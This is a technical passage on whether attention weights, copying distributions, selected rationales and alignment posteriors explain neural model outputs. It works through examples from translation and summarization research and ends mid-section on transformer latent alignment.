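Gu and colleagues tested CopyNet on artificial rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Some rules required copying a random stretch of up to 15 symbols. When the stretch had to appear once in the output, CopyNet got the whole output right 93.7% of the time, compared with 69.4% for a network with attention but no copying. When it had to appear twice, the figures were 98.3% and 22.3%.

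CopyNet computes its copy scores separately from its attention weights, so a heat map of the attention weights doesn't show where it copied from. See, Liu and Manning (2017), in *Get To The Point*, used one distribution for both purposes. Their pointer-generator network computes attention weights $\alpha_j$ and a context vector in the usual way, then gives word $w$ the probability

$$P(w)=p_{\text{gen}}\,P_{\text{vocab}}(w)+(1-p_{\text{gen}})\sum_{j:\,x_j=w}\alpha_j$$

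The generation share $p_{\text{gen}}$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step, and $P_{\text{vocab}}$ is the network's ordinary distribution over the vocabulary.

Suppose the generation share is 0.4, the vocabulary distribution gives "Oslo" 0.05, and "Oslo" occurs twice in the article, with weights 0.5 and 0.2. The probability of writing "Oslo" is then

$$0.4\times 0.05+0.6\times(0.5+0.2)=0.02+0.42=0.44$$

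On news articles, the pointer-generator raised the ROUGE-1 score, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, from 31.3 to 36.4. It copied "muhammadu buhari" where the ordinary network wrote a marker for an unknown word. The generation share averaged 0.53 by the end of training but only 0.17 when the network wrote summaries by itself. In those summaries, an average of 83% of the probability over output words therefore came directly from the attention weights.

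### What a copying weight explains

The copying term is linear in the weights. Taken alone, each source position would predict its own word with probability 1, so the weighted average of these predictions gives each word the sum of the weights on its occurrences. The sum is the same whether the positions are averaged before or after predicting. This is true only of the copying term with the generation share held fixed. The generation share and the vocabulary distribution also depend on the weights, but nonlinearly, through the context vector.

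The weights therefore show exactly how much probability copying supplied. In the example, copying supplied 0.42 of the 0.44, with 0.30 from the first "Oslo" and 0.12 from the second. The weights also determine the effect of erasing an occurrence. Removing the first from the copying term and rescaling the other weights raises the weight on the second from 0.2 to 0.4, so the output probability falls to 0.26. In an ordinary classifier, this calculation would also require the contribution of each encoder state.

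Alternative weights are also much less of a problem in these models. If the generation share and the vocabulary distribution stay fixed, two sets of weights give the same output distribution only when every word keeps the same total weight. Moving weight between the two occurrences of "Oslo" leaves the output unchanged, but moving it from "Oslo" to "was" does not.

The weights don't explain why the network selected those positions. It scored them using encoder states that already mix information from other words, so it could have selected "Oslo" because of a different part of the sentence. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) describes two ways a transformer could find the next item to copy. It could compute the item's position or look for a place in the input where the preceding words match what it has just written. A weight of 0.5 would look the same under either method, but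 the second can fail when a phrase occurs several times in the input. The paper concludes from copying errors that frontier models don't follow either method exactly.

The weights are also less informative about words that the network generates. See and colleagues give the example of a summary that contains "beat" although the article does not. The network may attend to "victorious" and "win" when it generates "beat", and those weights have to be interpreted like any other soft attention. Even the 0.02 that generation contributed to "Oslo" may depend on the article, so 0.42 measures explicit copying and not the article's whole influence.

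### Copying in current language models

Copying mechanisms of this kind fell out of favour when transformers became standard, because self-attention can already retrieve any earlier word. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) revived them for language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. They added an output component that spreads weights over the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) and, as in the pointer-generator, sums the weights on repeated tokens. The model turns on copying by giving probability $c$ to a special copy symbol. It can then reduce copying by putting weight $s$ on a "sink" that stands for no position, so the copying share is $c(1-s)$. With $c=0.8$ and $s=0.25$, the share would be 0.6, as in the "Oslo" example.

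At 1.7 billion parameters, the addition raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 0.4 to 0.9 points. The largest gains, 2.5 to 4.0 points, came on LAMBADA, where the word to predict often appears earlier in the passage. Godey and Artzi attribute the improvement mainly to a better training signal. They didn't test whether the copying weights explain the model's predictions.

Ordinary transformers copy with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. On a short random sequence repeated once, Godey and Artzi counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models and 4 in models with the copying component. Much of the copying had apparently moved to that component, where the weights are output probabilities. But some induction heads remained, so the model could still copy through its ordinary output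 layer, and a low copying share doesn't prove that a word was not copied.

LargePiG (2025) builds a pointer-generator from an existing language model instead of training one. According to *BLooP* (2026), it takes attention weights from particular layers, converts them into a distribution over words, and sets how much to copy by comparing predictions across layers. The attention weights therefore determine part of the new system's output, but this is not evidence about what they did in the original model, which never used them as word probabilities.

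### Predicting from selected words only

For classification, where there is nothing to copy, another design bases the prediction on only part of the text. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, split the model into a selector and a predictor. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. Unlike attention weights, these probabilities don't have to sum to 1. The model then samples a yes-or-no choice $z_t$ for each word, and the predictor sees only the chosen words, called the rationale. Because the selection happens before the predictor's encoder runs, the predictor's states can't encode the text of words outside the rationale.

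Nobody tells the selector which words are right. Training minimises the expected value of

$$\|\hat{y}(z)-y\|^2+\lambda_1\sum_t z_t+\lambda_2\sum_t|z_t-z_{t-1}|$$

The first term is the prediction error, the second penalises long rationales, and the third penalises scattered ones. Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2=2\lambda_1$. In "a lavish bore", keeping only "bore" then gives a penalty of $3\lambda_1$, counting only changes between adjacent words. Adding "lavish" raises the penalty to $4\lambda_1$, while adding "a" instead raises it to $6\lambda_1$ because it leaves a gap.

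The beer reviews average 145 words, and a review of that length has more than $10^{43}$ possible selections of words, so training can't sum over them all. Instead, it samples a few selections and makes those with lower loss more likely, much as hard attention does with positions.

The models were trained to predict ratings for a beer's appearance, smell and palate. Their selected words were compared with about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked the sentences on each aspect. The share of selected words that fell in the right sentences was 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. For an attention model's highest-weighted words, with about as many words selected, the figures were 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. These figures measure plausibility. The argument for faithfulness rests on the design, since the predictor received only the selected words.

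The selector and the predictor are difficult to train together. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, call this a "chicken and egg" problem because the selector needs a good predictor to learn which words matter, and the predictor needs good selections to learn the task. They train a small model's selector to imitate the keep-or-drop probabilities of a larger trained model. They report better predictions on film reviews and on images, where the model selects patches instead of words.

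Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoid joint training. The paper brought together Jain and Wallace with Wiegreffe and Pinter, who had argued on opposite sides the year before. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it to score the words, for example by attention weight.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken span, and discard the rest.
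3. Train a new classifier on the shortened texts alone.

The scores need not be faithful to the first classifier, because the explanation is for the second, which receives only the text kept in step 2. All the models use BERT, a transformer trained on large amounts of text before it learns the task. The table gives the mean F1 score in each case for single words or unbroken spans, whichever scored higher.

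| Task (share of text kept) | Full text | Lei and colleagues' method | FRESH, attention | FRESH, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (20%) | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| AG News (20%) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Clinical trial abstracts (10%) | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Film reviews (30%) | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Questions on passages (20%) | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

FRESH lost little accuracy on long film reviews but 9 points on SST, where 20% of a sentence is three or four words. FRESH was also more stable across random seeds. The jointly trained model's F1 on SST ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

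Attention weights work well here for finding useful words, but this is a lower standard than the one Jain and Wallace applied. A user who needs to understand the first classifier learns nothing certain about it from the rationale, because the second classifier may decide differently.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify film reviews from the rationales alone. People were right 92% of the time with FRESH's unbroken spans and 84% of the time with random spans of the same length. Being able to guess the label from a rationale is therefore weak evidence that the rationale is good.

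### When the selection carries the label

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. This is true of the predictor, but the selector reads the whole input. Changing a word outside the rationale can change which words the selector keeps and thereby change the prediction. A defendant's ethnicity may therefore have influenced the outcome even if it doesn't appear in the rationale. Jain and colleagues concede that their method can't show why it selected a particular rationale.

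*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a hidden classifier reads the whole review and classifies it as positive or negative. The selector then passes on the first word if the decision was "positive" and the first two words if it was "negative", so the predictor only has to count the words. The predictor sees only this rationale, yet the rationale does not explain the decision. A less obvious selector could pass on the three most negative words whenever the hidden decision was "negative", and that rationale would look sensible.

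The usual training objective doesn't rule out coded rationales. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes that objective as maximising the mutual information between the rationale and the label, which is how much knowing one tells about the other. A coded rationale can have very high mutual information with the label. Training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, as Dai and Goebel propose, could also pass on any such code.

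Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, looked for signs of this in trained models. They trained a new classifier to predict the original model's decision from only the pattern of kept and dropped positions, without any words. For Lei and colleagues' method, it was right 69.1% of the time on IMDB, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on AG News, where chance is 25%. For FRESH, it was right 54.2% and 35.4% of the time. Separate training may reduce the problem, since a FRESH selector gets no feedback from its predictor, but on the clinical trial abstracts the new classifier was more accurate with FRESH's patterns than with the joint method's.

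These results show that the pattern contains information about the label, but not that the predictor uses it, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge. A selector that picks words only for their relevance, and not to signal the label, could also produce such a pattern. For example, if the verdict tends to come at the end of negative reviews, the selector will keep later words in those reviews.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, identify a less obvious way the label can leak, in which the selector creates a false clue by sampling unevenly. Suppose "bottle" is equally common in good and bad beer reviews, but the selector happens to keep it mostly in bad ones. The predictor then learns that "bottle" means a bad review, although the original data doesn't support this. Liu and colleagues search for such links by attacking the predictor, then train it not to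 rely on them. This addresses the leak but doesn't explain the selector's other choices.

The models' choices of rationale are hard to predict. Zheng and colleagues replaced single words in SST sentences with near-synonyms and considered only cases where the prediction stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 34% of cases for one model and 23% for another. They then showed graduate students ten of a model's decisions and asked them to match rationales to the original and altered sentences. The students got 45 of 80 right, close to chance.

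### Sparse weights over mixed states

A milder way to restrict what a model uses is to keep soft attention but force most of its weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax, a replacement for softmax, subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

$$\alpha_j=\max(e_j-\tau,\,0),\qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_j\alpha_j=1$$

In the toy review "a lavish bore", softmax turned scores of 0, 0.69 and 1.95 into weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Sparsemax turns the same scores into 0, 0 and 1. The heat map then shades only "bore", but in a BiLSTM the state at "bore" still contains information about "lavish".

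In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) calculated how evenly the input words influenced each encoder state, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). For BiLSTMs, the averages were 0.71 on IMDB and 0.93 on SST with softmax, and 0.72 and 0.91 with sparsemax. Even when sparse weights select only a few states, each of those states still depends on many words.

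Meister and colleagues also found that, on IMDB, attention agreed less with the gradient importance of words as they made the weights sparser. They suggest that sparsity pushes the model to mix information across states, but the evidence for this is weak, because they measured almost no extra mixing under sparsemax. Part of the drop in agreement may also be an artefact of the statistic, a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties. If only five words in a 179-word review have non-zero weights, the other 174 are tied, and even perfect agreement on every untied pair gives a τ of only 0.24. Meister and colleagues cite a contrary result by Treviso and Martins (2020), who found that sparsity made attention more useful for explaining decisions.

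Recent work makes self-attention itself sparse. This is more promising because self-attention moves information between positions in a transformer, so a weight of exactly zero closes one route by which words could mix. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares two small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both add correctly, but the ordinary one spreads its attention widely. The sparse one attends first to the two digits it has to add and then, in the next layer, to the carry if there is one.

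Addition has a known procedure to compare the attention weights with, which most language tasks lack. But the addition study is only a small illustration in the paper, whose main method fine-tunes a trained language model until its attention is sparse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the need for this fine-tuning as the method's limitation. As with the Diversity LSTM, the clearer attention patterns describe the new model and may not describe the original.

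## What is learned by inferring the alignment after seeing the output

A translation system computes its attention weights from the source sentence and the words it has already written, then uses these weights to choose the next word. The chosen word therefore can't affect the weights. For this reason, Chatterjee, Sarawagi and Jyothi (2022), in *Accurate Online Posterior Alignments for Principled Lexically-Constrained Decoding*, call an alignment read from such weights a "prior" alignment.

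Attention weights are set before the output word is chosen, which is a drawback if the heat map is supposed to explain one particular output. Suppose an English translation could continue equally well with "yesterday" or "the minister". A good system splits its weight between the two German counterparts and then writes one of the English options. The heat map shows the same split whichever option it writes, even though each has only one plausible source.

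Deng and colleagues argue that latent alignment models can do better because, once the output is known, one can work backwards to the position it probably came from. They call this "a better basis for model analysis".

### From the prior to the posterior

In a latent alignment model, the attention weight $\alpha_j$ is the prior probability of choosing position $j$, and $f(h_j)_y$ is the probability that the network would give output $y$ from that position alone. Bayes' rule combines them into the alignment posterior:

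$$p(z=j\mid y)=\frac{\alpha_j\,f(h_j)_y}{\sum_k \alpha_k\,f(h_k)_y}$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood of the output, and the numerator is position $j$'s contribution to it, so the posterior is each position's share of the output's probability.

The earlier example had two positions with weights 0.6 and 0.4. The first position alone would give the likely word a probability of 0.9, and the second alone would give it 0.1. The calculation below assumes that only one other word is possible.

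| Word that appears | From the first position | From the second | Total | Posterior for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely word | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| Other word | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

The attention weights are 0.6 and 0.4 in both rows, so a heat map would shade the first position more heavily even when the output almost certainly came from the second. The 0.6 is correct as an average of the first position's two posteriors, weighted by how likely each word is, but an average over possible outputs can poorly describe the one the model produced.

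The ratio of posterior to prior is $f(h_j)_y/p(y)$, so a position gains probability when it predicts the word better than the mixture does. Seeing the output doesn't change the distribution over positions if every position predicts the word equally well, or if one position already has all the weight. It changes the distribution most when the weights are spread out and the positions favour different words.

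Seeing the output can change the alignment probabilities drastically. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, gives an example with two possible sources, whose probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. The first source gives a certain word a probability of 0, and the second gives it 0.8. The word's overall probability is therefore 0.04, all of it from the second source. If the word appears, the probability of the second source rises from 0.05 to a posterior of 1.

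The same rule applies to the pointer-generator network that gave "Oslo" a probability of 0.44, of which 0.30 came from copying its first occurrence, 0.12 from copying its second and 0.02 from generation. The probability of copying was 0.6 before the word appeared and 0.42/0.44, or about 95%, afterward. That 95% consists of 68% for the first occurrence and 27% for the second. If the network had produced a word that the article doesn't contain, the posterior probability of copying would have been 0, however high the prior probability was.

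### Training with an inference network

To compute the exact posterior, the network has to make a separate prediction from every source position, which is also why training with the marginal likelihood takes so much computation. Deng and colleagues' main proposal, variational attention, avoids this by training a second network, the inference network, to estimate the posterior. In translation, the inference network reads the whole source sentence and the whole target sentence with BiLSTMs. For each target word, it outputs a distribution $q$ over the source positions. It shares word vectors with the translator, but its other parameters are separate.

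The two networks train together on one objective, the evidence lower bound:

$$\log p(y)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log f(x,z)_y]-\text{KL}(q\,\|\,\alpha)$$

The first term is higher when $q$ puts more weight on positions that predict the actual word well. The second penalizes $q$ for moving away from the attention weights, which the translator computed without seeing that word.

By Bayes' rule, $\alpha_j f(h_j)_y$ equals $p(y)\,p(z=j\mid y)$. Substituting this into the bound shows how far it falls short:

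$$\log p(y)-\text{bound}=\text{KL}\bigl(q\,\|\,p(z\mid y)\bigr)$$

KL divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are identical, so the bound is tight exactly when $q$ is the true posterior. Setting $q$ equal to the attention weights gives hard attention's bound, which is loose whenever seeing the output would change the alignment. These are the values for the likely word in the example:

| $q$ | Expected log probability | Penalty | Bound |
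|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.4 (the prior, as in hard attention) | −0.984 | 0 | −0.984 |
| 0.75, 0.25 | −0.655 | 0.050 | −0.705 |
| 0.93, 0.07 (the posterior) | −0.257 | 0.288 | −0.545 |
| 1, 0 | −0.105 | 0.511 | −0.616 |

Only the posterior reaches −0.545, the log of the true probability, 0.58. Complete certainty about the first position makes the word easiest to predict, but the penalty is larger than the gain.

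In the cheaper version of the method, training on one word goes through these steps:

1. The inference network reads both sentences and computes $q$.
2. The program samples one position from $q$, and the translator predicts the word from that position alone.
3. The translator also makes an ordinary soft-attention prediction, which serves as a baseline.
4. Training adjusts the translator to make the correct word more likely from the sampled position, and adjusts the attention weights and $q$ to bring them closer together.
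5. Training also makes the sampled position more likely under $q$ if it predicted the word better than the baseline did, and less likely if it did worse.

In the example, soft attention gives the likely word a probability of 0.608. A sample of the first position scores $\ln(0.9/0.608)$, about 0.4, and a sample of the second scores about −1.8. Without the baseline, both scores would be negative, and the inference network would have to learn from the difference between them. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average adjustment unchanged but makes the adjustments from single samples less noisy. Deng and colleagues found that training didn't work adequately without the baseline, so their alternative still depends on soft attention.

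The inference network needs the output as an input, so it isn't used when translating a new sentence. The translator instead uses its attention weights as the prior and averages the predictions from all positions, or from the five with the most weight. Using only five barely changed BLEU but raised perplexity from 6.08 to 6.42.

### Better translations, but not better answers about images

Deng and colleagues tested variational attention on the same tasks as the other objectives, translation and answering questions about images. The first row of the table gives results for a version that sums over all positions during training instead of sampling one.

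| Version | Translation: perplexity | BLEU | Entropy of weights | Question answering: loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 6.08 | 33.68 | 0.54 | 1.69 | 58.44 |
| One sampled position | 6.17 | 33.30 | 0.52 | 1.75 | 57.52 |
| Dirichlet (mixtures of positions) | 7.58 | 30.05 | 2.02 | – | – |

In translation, variational attention did better than soft attention, which had a perplexity of 7.17 and a BLEU score of 32.77. It also slightly outperformed training on the exact marginal likelihood, which scored 6.34 and 33.29, even though it optimises only a lower bound on it. Deng and colleagues suggest that the attention weights get a better training signal because the inference network sees the whole target sentence. If so, seeing the output during training improves the weights that the translation model later computes without seeing it. On a larger English-to-German dataset,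 BLEU was 24.10 with soft attention and 24.98 with variational attention.

The entropy of 0.54 describes these prior weights, not the posterior. It corresponds to an even spread over about 1.7 positions, compared with 3.5 for soft attention, so heat maps of the prior weights are sharper.

On questions about images, the version that sums over all positions matched the exact marginal's loss of 1.69, but it scored below both soft attention (58.93) and the exact marginal (60.33). Deng and colleagues say that some applications depend heavily on a good estimate of the posterior, and that they had to design this task's inference network around the structure of the problem. An answer such as "yes" also gives little information about which part of the image it came from, whereas a translated word often has one obvious source.

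The Dirichlet version was meant to keep the alignment uncertain while letting the model use several positions at once. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of weights, so each sample is a blend of positions instead of a single one. This is closer to soft attention, but it translated worse than even hard attention. From a random start, the inference network settled on uniform, uninformative parameters, so Deng and colleagues first trained the model without it. Even then, the weights stayed spread out, equivalent to about 7.5 equally weighted positions. Two other distributions over blends didn't solve the problem.

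### Whether seeing the output corrects the alignment

Deng and colleagues plot the prior and the inference network's estimate for a handful of sentences. In one, the estimate links "turning" to "verwandelt", the German verb it translates, a link the prior misses. In another, the estimate correctly matches the clause "that's my brand" to its German equivalent. Both distributions misalign "-ial", the second piece of "territorial", although the estimate aligns the rest of the phrase correctly.

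An anonymous reviewer saw little evidence that the alignments of Deng and colleagues were easier to interpret, and pointed out that only one figure addressed the question. The objection still applies to the published paper, which illustrates the corrections but doesn't count how often seeing the output improves or worsens an alignment.

Chatterjee and colleagues provide such a measurement for transformers. They added a small attention module to a trained translation model and compared two versions of the module, only one of which received the output word. On German-to-English translation, including the word reduced the alignment error rate, a measure of disagreement with human word alignments, from 23.4 to 15.5. It also reduced the error rate in the other nine translation directions they tested. This is good evidence that the output contains information about the alignment that the prior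 lacks. Peter and colleagues had already improved alignments in 2017 by feeding the current target word to the attention module, according to *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (2019).

The information has a practical use in translation with required terms. A client may insist, for instance, that the German "dealer" becomes "pusher" in English. One standard method makes sure that required words appear but ignores which source words they translate, and in one example it produced "brought to justice before the law also pusher". Chatterjee and colleagues multiply the probability of a required word by the posterior probability that it is aligned with the right part of the source:

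$$p(y,\,z\in S)=p(y)\sum_{j\in S}p(z=j\mid y)$$

Here $S$ is the set of source positions that the required word should translate. In the example, the new method put "pusher" where "dealer" had been. Across five datasets, it raised BLEU, measured only on the required words and their immediate neighbours, by an average of 0.7 points. For this benefit, the posterior only has to estimate correctly which words correspond, and it doesn't have to explain how the translator works.

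### Passing the posterior to the next step

Many recurrent decoders pass the context vector from one step to the next, so the choice of a word depends partly on where the decoder attended for the previous one. But the decoder computes each context vector with the prior weights, before it chooses that step's word. The vector would be the same whichever word the decoder chose, so it can't show which source position the word came from. The next step also receives the previous word, but the decoder has to infer the source position itself.

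Shankar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, argue that ordinary attention doesn't adequately model how the alignments and outputs in a sequence depend on one another. They start from the joint distribution of alignments and outputs and make two changes to attention. First, the model averages predictions, as the exact latent alignment model does, instead of encoder states. Second, after each output word, it computes the posterior over alignments given that word and passes this to the next step in place of the prior.

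In the running example, the two positions have scores of 2.2 and −2.2. If each position's state is just its score, the prior weights give a context of 0.44 whichever word appears. The posterior weights give about 1.9 after the likely word and −1.6 after the other word. The next step therefore receives a different context depending on whether the translation has just covered the first source word or the second, which helps if the second still needs translating.

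The posterior attention models had better BLEU scores and more accurate alignments than existing attention models on five translation tasks and two word-inflection tasks. Some of the improvement over soft attention probably comes from averaging predictions, since Shankar and colleagues had already improved on soft attention by doing this without passing on a posterior. *Effective Exploitation of Posterior Information for Attention-Based Speech Recognition* (2020) applies the idea of using output information in attention to speech recognition.

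The design also changes what the posterior can explain. In Deng and colleagues' model, the posterior is an inference about a word already written and does not affect what the translator does next. In a posterior attention model, it is an input to the next step, so a researcher could test its influence by replacing it with the prior and checking whether the following words change. This would test the posterior's role in producing the next word, but not its role in producing the word from which the model inferred it.

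### Whether the posterior explains the output

The case for the posterior is strongest when the model actually predicts by averaging over positions, because the posterior then divides the output's probability exactly among them, using only numbers the model computed. The posterior is also more relevant because it takes the output into account. Someone who asks why a system wrote "Oslo" wants to know where that word came from, rather than where the next word was likely to come from before the system chose it.

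A source can account for most of a word's probability and still have little effect on it. Chedid separates how strongly the evidence supports a source from how much the prediction depends on it. In one of his examples, two sources have prior probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 and give a word probabilities of 0.70 and 0.69, so the mixture gives it 0.6995. If the word appears, the posterior for the first source is about 0.95, yet removing that source would lower the word's probability only to 0.69. The first source probably produced the word, but the second would have predicted it almost as well, and this redundancy also complicates erasure tests.

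Applying Bayes' rule to a soft-attention network is harder to justify. One can still compute a posterior by feeding each state to the output layer separately, but the result describes a different model. In the earlier example, each of two equally weighted positions would on its own have given the third output a probability of 0.27, while their blend gave it 0.91. The formula assigns each position a posterior of 0.5, but these are shares of the 0.27, which the network never used. They leave out the effect of blending, which made the output so likely.

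A similar problem arises with the module that Chatterjee and colleagues trained to reproduce alignment labels while keeping the translator's parameters fixed. The module is "posterior" in that it sees the output, but it doesn't apply Bayes' rule to the translator's own predictions. The translator's output would be the same without the module. A more accurate alignment from the module shows which words correspond, but the translator may still have used other parts of the sentence.

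The inference network in variational attention is closer to the translator because its training objective depends on the translator's attention weights and predictions, but its output is still only an estimate of the posterior. If the true posterior is 0.93 on the first position and 0.07 on the second, a network that puts all its probability on the first lowers the bound by only 0.07 nats compared with the true posterior. Training therefore does little to discourage the network from leaving a less likely alignment out of the heat map.

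The inference network can also differ from the exact posterior because it takes the whole target sentence as input. In Deng and colleagues' translation model, the source position chosen for a target word affects only that word, so once the word and everything before it are known, later words don't change the exact posterior. If later words led the network to a more sensible alignment, the result would be more plausible to a person but further from the translation model's own posterior. When faithfulness matters, it would be safer to compute the exact posterior from the translator, which takes one prediction per source position and is practical for a few sentences.

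Even the exact posterior is over encoder states, which also carry information from other words. A posterior of 0.95 for "good" in "not good" therefore does not show which of the two words mattered. The model also has to align every output word with some source position. In one translation, the English word "orientation" had no direct counterpart in the German sentence, and both soft attention and the variational model's prior aligned it with a comma. IBM's early translation models avoided this problem by allowing an output word to have no source.

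During training, the inference network sees a reference translation written by a person, so the posterior explains that translation rather than the system's own output. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise forced the system to follow the reference translation when they measured alignment errors, because the human alignments exist only for that translation. This is the right way to compare alignments, but the system might have produced a different translation without that constraint.

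The posterior depends on the positions' predictions only through their ratio, so it can strongly favour one position even for a word that the system would almost never write. In the running example, the first position's posterior was 0.93 when the two positions gave the word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and it would also have been 0.93 with probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001. To explain the system's behaviour, one has to compute the posterior for the words it actually produced and report their probabilities as well.

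### Whether transformer weights are already posterior probabilities

Some accounts of transformers describe attention weights as posterior probabilities. This is compatible with describing them as a prior, because the two descriptions are based on different evidence. Chedid treats the query as the evidence and asks when the weights are the probabilities of a hidden source given the query, using a construction that follows Gabbur and colleagues (2021).

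The construction assumes that a hidden source $j$ generates the query $q$ by adding random noise to its own key $k_j$. The noise is Gaussian, with a variance of $\sqrt{d_k}$ in every direction, where $d_k$ is the length of a key. If $\pi_j$ is the source's probability before the query is known, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(j\mid q)\;\propto\;\pi_j\exp\!\left(\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}-\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

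The first term in the exponent is the usual attention score. The second is a penalty on long keys, which has no counterpart in a transformer. It makes no difference if all the keys have the same length and all the sources are equally likely beforehand. Otherwise, the prior has to cancel it:

$$\pi_j\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\|k_j\|^2}{2\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

With this prior, the posterior probabilities are exactly the standard attention weights. For example, when $d_k$ is 64, it assigns a key with a squared length of 32 2.7 times the probability of a key with a squared length of 16.

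This result is correct, but we can learn little about trained models from it. Such a prior exists for any finite set of keys, so the equation also holds for a head with random parameters. We can therefore read the weights as posterior probabilities whether or not training has taught the head to infer where useful information comes from. Chedid does not claim that training does this, and writes that the assumptions "need not describe trained heads".

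Even if the assumptions hold, the weights are a posterior only with respect to the query and are still a prior for the output, because the transformer computes them before the next token is known. Chedid describes a special case in which each value vector is itself a distribution over the next token. If two sources have weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and assign three possible tokens probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), attention averages these to (0.65, 0.15, 0.20), which is the correct prediction. If the third token then appears, a second use of Bayes' rule gives the second source a probability of 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.20 = 0.625, so it is the more likely origin of the token despite its lower attention weight.

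In an ordinary transformer, value vectors aren't distributions over tokens. Under Chedid's assumptions, the average of these vectors is the best estimate of the hidden source's vector by squared error, but it may lack information needed to predict the next token. Combining several heads doesn't remove the problem. Their outputs form a single posterior average only if one probability model fits all the heads at once.

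A full alignment posterior would also take far more computation for a transformer than for a recurrent translator with one attention step per word. Deng and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the best translation models used the equivalent of about 150 attention queries for each word. If each query chose one of 20 source positions, there would be about $10^{195}$ combinations to sum over. One of the paper's reviewers asked for a test of variational attention on a transformer, but the published version doesn't include one.

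## Attention compared with human word alignments

Translation allows a check on attention that sentiment classification doesn't, because bilingual people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. Older phrase-based systems built each phrase of the output from one phrase of the source, so their alignments recorded how they had produced the translation. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, describes such an alignment as an explanation of the translation. Neural systems don't build translations phrase by phrase, although the survey says it is tempting to read their attention weights as explanations too. Weights that agree with human alignments are therefore plausible, but they may not be faithful to how the model produced the translation.

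### Alignment error rate

Annotators mark unambiguous links between words as "sure" and ambiguous ones as "possible". Let $S$ be the sure links, $P$ the possible links (which include the sure ones) and $A$ the links that a system proposes. The alignment error rate (AER), which Och and Ney introduced in 2000, is

$$\text{AER}=1-\frac{|A\cap S|+|A\cap P|}{|A|+|S|}$$

Suppose "Ich habe das Haus gesehen" is translated as "I saw the house". The sure links are I–Ich, saw–gesehen, the–das and house–Haus, and saw–habe is a possible link. A system proposes I–Ich, saw–habe, the–Haus and house–Haus. Two of its links are sure and three are either sure or possible, so the alignment error rate (AER) is 1 − (2 + 3)/(4 + 4) = 37.5%. If the system had left "the" unlinked, the AER would have been 1 − (2 + 3)/(3 + 4) ≈ 28.6%, so leaving doubtful words unlinked can lower the AER.

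Researchers usually link each translated word to the source word with the largest attention weight, so every translated word gets a link, even if it should have none. Many also train a system for the opposite direction and merge the two sets of links. *Jointly Learning to Align and Translate with Transformer Models* (Garg et al.) reports an experiment in which merging reduced the alignment error rate (AER) from about 67% to 54.8%. The share of links that were correct rose from about a third to 94%, but the merged set contained only 30% of the human links.

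### Matches and displacements in recurrent systems

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, compared the attention of recurrent translation systems with the output of fast-align, a statistical program based on IBM's Model 2. They measured how often the source word that fast-align chose also had the largest attention weight. The two matched for 72.5% to 78.0% of words in five translation directions, including English to German, but for only 14.9% from German to English.

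In Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English example, every attention link appears to be off by one position. They knew of no intuitive explanation, and the system translated well. Because recurrent encoder states mix neighbouring words, a model can attend to the position next to a word and still get that word's information, but a heat map of this system's attention would mislead a reader about almost every word.

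Fast-align makes mistakes too, which may account for some of the disagreement in the other five directions. Some of the disagreement may also help the system translate. Koehn and Knowles suggest that a system translating a verb may attend to its subject and object to determine the verb's meaning. Ghader and Monz (2017), in *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, likewise attribute the difference between attention and alignment to context words that influence the translation. They found that closer agreement with alignments doesn't always help a system predict the next word.

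### A transformer with a latent alignment

Transformers complicate the comparison because each decoder layer has several heads that attend to the source. Bahar, Makarov and Ney (2020), in *Investigation of Transformer-based Latent Attention Models for Neural Machine Translation*, tried to improve the alignments by giving a transformer a latent alignment, so that it averages predictions from separate positions. For each output word, their model takes these steps:

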